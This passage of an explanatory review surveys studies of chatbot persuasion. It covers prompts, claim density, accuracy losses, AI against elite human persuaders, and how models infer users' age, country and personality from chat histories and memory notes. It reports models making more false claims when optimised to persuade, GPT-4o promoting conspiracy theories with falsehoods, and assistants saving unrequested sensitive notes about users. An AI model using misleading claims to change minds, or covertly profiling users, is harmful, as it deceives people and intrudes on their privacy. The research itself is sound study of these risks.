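The information prompt had the largest effect, at 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for the basic prompt. Averaged across the experiments, it beat the basic prompt by 2.29 pp, and the next-best prompt did so by 1.37 pp. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigns in which volunteers listen at length before they argue, and a nine-minute chat may be too short for that. The mega prompt, which let models choose their strategy, was also less effective than the information prompt, so the models did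 not settle on the most effective strategy.

To see what set the successful prompts apart, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The information prompt produced the most claims. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the others. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

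The researchers think claim density is a key mechanism, and their later contests between AI and expert humans show a similar association. But they randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more expert or spend less time on pleasantries, and either could change minds.

The reward model increased claim density in the Llama models by 1.15 claims per conversation. At the average slope of 0.30 pp per claim, that would explain about 0.35 pp of its 2.32 pp gain. Unless the true effect of a claim is much larger than that slope, the rest must come from something else, perhaps better claims, better timing or more tactful wording.

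### The same prompt on newer models

Chen and colleagues used exactly the same information prompt in their 2026 benchmark of seven commercial models, with 19,145 participants in the United States, and found no overall advantage. The following results, from their second experiment in November 2025, show the effect in percentage points on the share of participants who took the chatbot's side.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
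|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The drop for GPT-5 is the most convincing difference in the table, because GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 points, with much smaller margins of error. The gains for Claude and Grok could be due to chance, and they were below one point in the first experiment.

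A different model then rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. The information prompt led the chatbot to cite more sources and numbers, but citing them was not associated with changes of opinion. Suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. The change of opinion may have prompted the suggestion, because a chatbot is more likely to propose a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded.

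These findings do not overturn the original result, which rests on random assignment over hundreds of issues. Chen and colleagues tested only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants without legal status, and measured opinions on a five-point scale. But the findings do show that telling a model to add more facts does not always make it more persuasive. A newer model may already use as much evidence as its audience can absorb, and further instructions may then displace whatever else made it persuasive.

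### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the claims were true. They had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted those that scored above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. On a sample of messages, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

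| Change | Persuasive effect (pp) | Share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to Llama | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive dialogues added to Llama | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The information prompt made the most persuasive models much less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this prompt and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A model that makes more claims can still give the participant more true information in total, but the number of errors grows faster. For example, 25 claims at 62% accuracy include about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate ones, while 10 claims at 78% include about 8 and 2.

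But more persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. That pattern did not hold among commercial models. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released more than two years earlier.

### Whether falsehoods persuade

Based on two tests, Hackenburg and colleagues lean toward the view that inaccurate claims are a by-product of models producing claims in bulk, rather than the source of their persuasiveness. If so, developers could remove the errors without making the models much less persuasive. But if the inaccurate claims are what persuades people, making models more truthful would also make them less persuasive.

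In one test, researchers explicitly told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 percentage points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference within the range of chance. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about how false claims affect persuasion.

In the other test, they checked across all conditions whether more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion when the total number of claims stayed the same. They found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. With a fixed total, each extra inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one, so the result suggests that a false claim persuades people no more than a true one. But the result is consistent with false claims working as well as true ones, in which case every invented statistic still adds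 to the effect.

Experiments on quiz answers are consistent with this interpretation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found no evidence that assistants were more persuasive when they argued for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Falsehood mattered most clearly in a study of conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. With its normal safeguards, the model raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against it.

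In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the share of plainly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief those arguments produced shrank by almost two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories were still about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

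The lack of falsehoods may not explain the whole drop. A model told to be truthful may also hedge or concede more when defending a theory it rates as false. Costello and colleagues also recruited participants for the two experiments separately, so the comparison between them isn't randomized. Even so, the contrast with the political experiments makes sense. There are plenty of true statements for and against rent control, but nearly all the conspiracy theories that participants named were false, which left an honest advocate with few true statements to use.

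### All the levers together

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of a system designed for maximum persuasion. They trained a statistical model to predict the average change of opinion for each combination of language model, prompt, post-training and personalization. Personalization never added more than 1 percentage point by itself. To avoid rewarding lucky results, they made each prediction with a version of the statistical model that had not seen that case. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured the actual change of opinion.

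The effect in these 500 conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation in the study. Among participants who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.5 pp, compared with 15.2 pp. The persuaders made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average conversation. Participants therefore saw an average of six or seven inaccurate claims each, instead of about one.

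Nobody built this system and tested it on fresh participants. The 15.9 pp is an average over 500 conversations from the most promising conditions, with a margin of error of perhaps 1.5 to 2 points if ratings vary about as much as usual. It is not an upper limit, because the reward model could only choose among replies written under the same prompt. It could not, for example, pick a story at one turn and a statistic at the next. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a reward model that could choose across prompts would do better.

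## AI against expert human persuaders

Whether an effect of 10 percentage points is large depends partly on what a skilled person would have achieved in the same conversation. Early comparisons between AI and humans had conflicting results, and many used online crowd workers who had little reason to try hard.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, motivated human persuaders by paying them for success. Participants took a quiz of ten two-answer questions and earned money for correct answers. On each question, a persuader, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in a live chat for the right or wrong answer, which the researchers chose at random. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer humans argued for 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 percentage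 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6).

Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Misleading advice from humans reduced this to 62.4%, and from Claude to 55.1%. But quiz takers seem to have become warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Its lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further question, to about four points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Participants who had confidently resisted such an attempt followed Claude less often afterwards, whereas resisting a human made no difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over humans.

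Professional persuaders had no advantage over AI in writing either. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested messages from political consultants against messages by GPT-4 on 4,955 US participants. The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. GPT-4's ordinary messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for these positions and by 2.4 points when arguing against them. The advantage came from right-leaning messages, such as those claiming that elections are rigged, while left-leaning messages by GPT-4 and the consultants worked about equally well. With only three issues, a few weak messages from the consultants could have produced this pattern.

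*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the quiz experiment, and found practically no difference between AI and humans. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.8. But about three-quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single message, which suits AI less well than a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the result describes older models.

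### Four groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then tried to find the best human persuaders they could and give them good conditions. Their *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* appeared in June 2026 and was later revised. It reports four preregistered experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

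The first three experiments measured agreement with ten positions on UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. A website randomly matched participants with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, a neutral chatbot. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI persuaders used the information prompt that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

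The 132 random laypeople came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and formed a representative sample of the UK population. The researchers also held a tournament for 1,154 Prolific workers before the main experiments to find unusually talented amateurs. These workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks and four rounds, and the most persuasive workers advanced. The researchers invited about the top tenth to the first experiment, and 87 took part.

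The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions by vote, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. The debaters had three weeks' notice, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and held about five practice conversations each. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations during their careers. They received the issues a week in advance but no paid research time.

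Each group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned an average of about £8 per conversation, with the amount depending on how persuasive they were relative to AI.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
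| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

AI's effect was about 12.9 percentage points. The debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople, so selection and training do matter among humans. But AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over laypeople.

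AI also led on each of the ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the position at the start (the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 points among people who were already fairly favorable (the 75th percentile). Some of this gap may exist because favorable participants had less room to move up the scale.

About 4% to 5% of participants in these three experiments left before giving a second rating. In the first two, participants left more often when talking to a human persuader than to AI, which could have distorted the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated AI's lead under worst-case assumptions about who had left, and it remained positive.

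### Newer models and exceptional individuals

The researchers used six models as persuaders: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best. It is newer than Opus 4.1, which fits the idea that persuasive skill grows with each generation, but a single top performer doesn't establish a trend. The models also differ in developer, size and post-training, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the three experiments on attitudes, although these ran over several months. The results are much stronger evidence that leading models as a group beat experts than that each new model widens the gap.

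The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI average of 13.9 pp in those experiments. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 pp, for a debater who had received coaching.

These individual estimates are less certain than they look. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If the changes in rating have a standard deviation of about 18 points, the standard error for one debater is 18/√18, or more than 4 points. To deal with this, the researchers pulled each person's estimate toward their group's average, which is sensible but also makes everyone look more alike. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI. Chance alone would produce about 16 if all the humans were exactly as persuasive as AI, so these three are not evidence that any debater was more persuasive.

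Hackenburg and colleagues calculate from the spread within each group that a new persuader of the same kind would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI. The calculation assumes that talent is normally distributed. It is weak evidence about how an exceptional trial lawyer or salesperson would do, since such a person would not be typical of any of the four groups.

### Coaching the debaters

People have improved at board games by studying programs that beat them. To see whether the same would happen with persuasion, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 returned. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters used a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could ask what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript.

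When the debaters argued the same issues again, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement could be due to chance.

After coaching, AI's lead over the debaters was 4.1 points, down from 6.0 in the earlier experiment. (The 4.6 points in the table come from comparing the debaters with AI's average across three experiments.) Only about 1 point of the 1.9-point drop came from the debaters' improvement. The rest probably reflects a slightly lower estimate for AI in the second experiment.

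The comparison has no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so the one-point gain could come from extra practice or from the more motivated debaters being the ones who returned. Eight hours is also very little compared with the nine years these debaters had spent, on average, in competitive debating. The experiment shows that studying the AI for about a day does not close the gap, but the effect of a year of such training remains unknown.

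### Slowing the AI down

The other intervention made the AI write more like a human. In the first experiment, debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once. For a "constrained" version of the AI, the researchers set targets of 51 words per message and a 92-second delay.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not follow instructions on length exactly. Some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore changed the instruction every day so that the average over the whole experiment would come out right:

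new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected. If *E* is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. The formula matches the averages, but individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

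When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5).

This result suggests that, message for message, the AI's arguments were about as good as those of elite debaters. An AI that ties with coached champions while restricted to slow, short replies is still more persuasive than most people. But the constraint exists only in the laboratory, since someone who deploys a chatbot has no reason to make it wait a minute and a half before each reply.

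### Claims as an explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than human experts because it can put more information into a conversation. Unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the constrained version. When the AI was constrained, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and felt understood fell by only 6 or 7 points.

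The number of claims also tracked persuasion across the different groups of humans and models. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, it accounted for 89% of the variation in their average effects. Going from 12 to 37 claims multiplies the number by 3.08, which is 1.62 doublings, because 2 to the power of 1.62 is 3.08. If claims explain the whole difference between the two versions of the AI, then

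gain per doubling = 4.2 / 1.62 ≈ 2.6 pp

The coaching result provides a rough check. The debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise, so they must have gone from about 3 claims to about 4.6. That is 0.62 of a doubling, which should add about 1.6 points. The observed gain of 1.0 point is compatible with this, given its wide interval.

The tie between the coached debaters and the constrained AI fits the calculation less well. The AI made about 12 claims and the debaters about 4.6, a difference of 1.4 doublings. At 2.6 points per doubling, the AI should have won by 3.6 points, but the interval for its lead ends at 1.6. Either the debaters made up for making fewer claims in some other way, or claims matter less than the calculation assumes.

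An analysis in the paper also suggests that the number of claims could account for most of AI's lead over humans. When the researchers compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims and left out the constrained AI, the only group slowed experimentally, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI (with an interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more). When they included the constrained AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (from 0.1 less to 3.0 more). Both results are compatible with no difference, but including the constrained AI reverses the direction of the estimate.

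The experiment can't separate the effect of claims from the effects of other things the constraint changed. The constrained AI wrote much less text and left people waiting for most of the conversation. Participants also rated it 7.5 points more human-like. Any of these could have affected persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the constraint as a whole, so they can conclude that it removed AI's advantage, but not which of the changes was responsible. Separate tests could use, for example, long messages with few claims or short messages without a delay.

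Confident wording is another possible explanation. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14. But when Liu and colleagues analyzed several features of the texts together, length no longer significantly predicted whether people followed the advice. Words such as "completely" and "totally" did predict this, and Claude used them more often than the humans did. This is only a correlation, and such words may occur alongside other features of AI writing.

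Even if the estimate of 2.6 points per doubling of claims holds between 12 and 37 claims, it may not hold above 37. Six messages of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which take over seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute, or half of a typical conversation. Doubling the claims by doubling the text would raise the reading time to nearly 15 minutes, which is longer than the median conversation and leaves no time to reply. The AI could instead fit more claims into the same amount of text, but people may not absorb them.

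The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that took part in the experiments, suggests that models which give more and more information may eventually run out of reliable facts and use weaker or less accurate claims. The institute says this may be why the most persuasive models in its earlier research made more false claims. In the contests with experts, some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, while others were far less accurate.

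### Donations to Save the Children

In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, AI's effect on people's attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on their behavior, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations.

The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They again received £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

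In the June version of the paper, people who had talked to AI gave 17.2 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 points more than the control group. The difference between AI and canvassers was 10.8 points (interval 6.4 to 15.1), because more people gave something after talking to AI and those who gave made larger gifts. The revised version reports a gain of 14.7 points for AI.

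One percentage point of a £1 bonus is a penny, so even the largest of these effects is worth about 17 pence per person. Participants were also deciding about money they had only just received. AppcoUK's earlier campaign for the charity raised an average of £36.50 per donor, more than 36 times the largest gift possible in the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may do better or worse at influencing large or recurring donations, or votes.

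The low stakes might have favored the AI, although they don't explain its win on their own, because the canvassers were asking for the same small sums. A few good facts may be enough to persuade someone to give 30 pence, whereas a request for a monthly payment may depend more on whether they trust the person asking. Canvassers who are used to talking to people may also be less persuasive when they have to type.

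Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on seven fundraising techniques, although its instructions covered only one of them. The largest difference, 15 points, was for helping people plan how they would give. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is better across a broad range of techniques. But people who had decided to give, or who just liked the conversation, may have rated their partner highly on everything. This experiment also had no constrained AI, so it can't show whether speed and length explain the AI's lead in donations, as they seem to for attitudes.

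### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey. The median time since the conversation was ten months for the first two experiments, five months for the third, and four and a half months for the donation experiment.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
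| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

In a follow-up survey months later, AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 to 1.5 points. Most of the persuasive effect had disappeared for both AI and humans. AI's effect seems to have lasted somewhat better, but the share that remains is hard to estimate precisely when the effects are this small. The follow-up was not preregistered, and the people who answered it may differ from those who didn't.

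Most of the loss probably happens in the first weeks. If an effect faded at a constant rate and 15% was left after ten months, about 83% would remain after one month, but in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, only a little over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The comparison is loose because the models and issues were different.

Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. The original conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave. This matters less to a fundraiser than to someone trying to change public opinion, because the fundraiser keeps the donations already made. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election could also benefit from a short-lived effect. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations would sustain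 the effects or add to them.

### Where human persuaders might do better

Some of AI's advantage in speed came from the rules of the experiment. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may have slowed them compared with settings where they can paste prepared answers. A campaign worker with a file of good paragraphs could send far more than 54 words at a time. Since AI's lead vanished when the two sides wrote at the same speed and length, such a file might help more than a day of coaching did.

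The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and they could only write. A friend, doctor or union representative whom the audience already trusts might do better against AI. Humans may also do better in person, where rapport and standing count for more. Evidence on this is limited, but the studies the researchers cite suggest modest gains at most. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

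How much AI's lead matters in practice also depends on what each conversation replaces. If a campaign uses AI instead of its canvassers to talk to the same people, it gains about 5.9 points per conversation, the difference between AI's effect and the canvassers'. If AI reaches people who would otherwise have heard no argument, the campaign gains the full 12.9 points, provided they stay in the conversation as long as the paid participants did.

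## What a model can infer about a user from conversation

Unlike the persuaders in these contests, an everyday assistant may have months of conversations with the same user about work, health, money and family. It can draw on what the user has told it and on what it infers about the user but was never told.

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the writing of real Reddit users and asked it to infer their location, income, gender and other attributes. GPT-4 was right up to 85% of the time, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats*. But people write Reddit posts for an audience, and they mostly use chatbots in private to get something done. Two studies from 2026 therefore tested inference on people's ChatGPT histories.

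### Age, gender and country

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analyzed the conversation histories of 1,057 paid participants in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A survey and the recruitment platform's records supplied each person's age, gender and country, which served as the correct answers for checking predictions.

The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to find and remove messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. It could name any country, not just the four in the study.

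Zaman and Garimella report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision with recall. For gender, for example, precision is the share of the model's "female" guesses that are right, and recall is the share of women it identifies. Accuracy, the share of all users the model got right, can also be calculated from their figures.

| Attribute | F1, model | F1, always guessing the largest group | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, always guessing the largest group |
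|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 | 52% | 40% |

The model's lead over a constant guess looks larger in F1 because always guessing the same group scores zero for every other group. The model's accuracy was 38 points higher than the constant guess's for country but only 10 points higher for gender, since two-thirds of the participants were men. For age, the model's F1 was barely above the 0.48 of a conventional classifier that used measured features of the logs.

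The result for country may depend heavily on obvious clues. Brazilians were identifiable mostly because they wrote in Portuguese. The paper is also inconsistent about whether place names were removed. Its introduction describes removing them, but its methods section describes that step only for a separate count of what users disclose. A mention of Lagos or rupees would make the country easy to guess.

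More text helped the model infer age, but usually not gender or country. When the model got a user's gender or country right, it had typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of the user's history, the smallest amount tested. When it got age right, it needed a median of 70% of the history. A larger model was also more accurate. On test samples of 100, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right about 68% of countries, 62% of genders and 38% of age brackets, compared with 83%, 76% and 51% for a 70-billion-parameter model. These samples are small and the two models differ in version as well as size, but the gain was similar for all three attributes.

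The model correctly identified only half of the women, often because it took questions about software or finance as a sign that the user was a man. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or the United Kingdom, citing their fluent English or technical skill. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or older.

Zaman and Garimella also tested attributes more directly useful to a political persuader, using data from 212 of the Indian participants. The model predicted which of three party options these people had voted for with an F1 score of 0.52 from their ChatGPT logs and 0.46 from their Google searches. Its score for predicting their level of education was well above both, at 0.78.

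### Personality

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 users in the United States and the United Kingdom, who also took a standard personality test. The researchers then trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three levels on each trait.

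Accuracy in guessing users' personality from their chats ranged from 35.0% to 61.8%, depending on the data, according to GeekWeek's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować*. Random guessing among three levels is right a third of the time, so the low end of this range is barely better than chance. The main example in the paper's abstract is extraversion, for which accuracy on conversations about relationships and personal reflection was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. That would mean an accuracy of 48% if the baseline was 33%, or 62% if it was 43%. Either way, the model put roughly four or five users in ten at the wrong level.

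*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the model predicted personality better from longer chat histories. Zufferey explains in Infobae's *¿La inteligencia artificial puede deducir la personalidad de los usuarios* (2026) that talk about relationships reveals more about extraversion, while talk about religion reveals more about conscientiousness because it tends to raise questions of duty.

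Interviews gave weaker results. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models transcripts of 555 interviews in which US adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation between a model's rating of a trait and the person's own test score was 0.25, for conscientiousness, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Although the ratings were inaccurate, they hardly changed when the researchers repeated the task. Correlations were higher with excerpts of about 1,000 words than with very short ones, but full transcripts did not raise them further.

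None of these three models was trained for the task, which may partly explain their poor results. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a system that reached an average correlation of 0.37 after training on more than 3 million job interviews. Asking the right questions seems to help even more, which gives an assistant an advantage over software that only reads old text. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot instructed to draw out relevant information averaged 0.44. By comparison, GPT models that read 200 Facebook status updates per person averaged 0.29 in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023).

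### Why a location is easier to infer than a trait

A single phrase can reveal where someone lives or works, but few phrases reveal personality. If a user asks for help with a message to a manager, for example, a model could guess at the user's personality and rate its certainty from 1 to 5. Researchers use the same scale when they prompt models to make such guesses. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), for instance, prompts the model for its three best guesses about each attribute, a certainty rating and the exact words that support the guesses.

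| What the user writes | What it suggests | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| "Help me ask my manager if I can swap Thursday's night shift." | Has a job with shifts | 5 |
| | Works in health care | 2 |
| "We're already two nurses down on the ward." | Works in a hospital | 5 |
| | Is a nurse | 4 |
| "My daughter has her GCSE maths exam on Friday morning." | Lives in England, Wales or Northern Ireland | 5 |
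| | Is between 35 and 55 | 4 |
| "I hate letting people down, so make it sound apologetic." | Is highly agreeable | 2 |
| "Priya could cover, but she lives in Whitby and it's an hour's drive." | Works in or near a town such as Middlesbrough or York | 4 |

The user wrote the last sentence because the assistant had asked who else could take the shift. The question was sensible for the task, but the answer narrowed the location of the user's workplace to a few towns.

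How much a sentence gives away depends on how much more likely one kind of person is to write it than another. Few people outside England, Wales and Northern Ireland have a child taking GCSEs, so one mention nearly settles the matter. The sentence about letting people down is much weaker evidence. Suppose a third of users are highly agreeable, and that 50% of them would write such a sentence in this situation, compared with 30% of everyone else. The probability that this user is highly agreeable is then

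(0.33 × 0.5) / (0.33 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.3) ≈ 0.45

The sentence raises the probability from 33% to 45%, so "not highly agreeable" is still the better guess. The user might just be afraid of the manager. A model needs to see a person in many situations to tell a trait from a reaction to one situation, and requests for spreadsheet help provide few.

The ground truth is also less exact for personality than for a fact such as whether someone works in York, because questionnaires measure traits like agreeableness with some error. If people's scores correlate at only 0.75 when they take the same test twice, even predictions based on perfect knowledge of the trait could not correlate with one score above √0.75, or about 0.87. Zhu and colleagues used a test with just two questions per trait, which adds to the measurement error.

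A model can also combine inferences. The example doesn't mention the user's gender, but suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to the user being a nurse, and that women make up 90% of nurses and 70% of other ward staff. The probability that the user is a woman is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%. If the model guessed "woman" for everyone who wrote these sentences, it would be right about most of them but wrong about every male nurse. The errors in Zaman and Garimella's study could have arisen this way even if the model had the proportions right, which it may not have.

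### Written notes and internal representations

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about the user and draws on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from the accounts of 80 users, most of them in Europe and the United States. Only 4% followed a message with words such as "remember" or "save", and ChatGPT wrote the rest without being asked.

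About half of the notes (52%) contained psychological information, such as a user's goals, feelings or beliefs. One note recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details such as health information unless the user asks, but 35% of participants had health information in their notes. GPT-4o did most of the classification. For the legal categories of personal data, it agreed with human coders on 74% of a sample, so the exact shares are uncertain.

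Most notes are fairly harmless, however. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) rated the privacy risk of 7,051 ChatGPT notes on a five-point scale and gave the lowest score to 78% of those about women and 85% of those about men. In January 2026, after Dash and colleagues had collected their data, OpenAI introduced a version of the system that summarizes what it has saved, as InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) reports.

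A user model can also exist without any notes. A language model turns the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to attributes of the user, such as age. To find these patterns, researchers record the activations for many conversations in which they know the user's age. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the age from the activations alone. If the probe also predicts age accurately in new conversations, the activations contain information about the user's age.

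In 2024, researchers at Harvard University and elsewhere used such probes in TalkTuner, a prototype that ran on an open Llama 2 chat model. A dashboard next to the conversation showed the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could watch the estimates change as they wrote, and could override them. The system then shifted the model's activations toward the chosen value, which changed the replies. That change is evidence that the model uses the information, whereas a probe alone shows only that the information is present. The researchers trained their probes on artificial conversations, and the probes may be less accurate on real ones.

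Written notes last until someone deletes or replaces them, and users can read them. The model forms its internal representation of the user anew from the text in its context. Deleting every note therefore does not stop a model from inferring in the next conversation that the user is probably a nurse.

### Predicting what will change a person's mind

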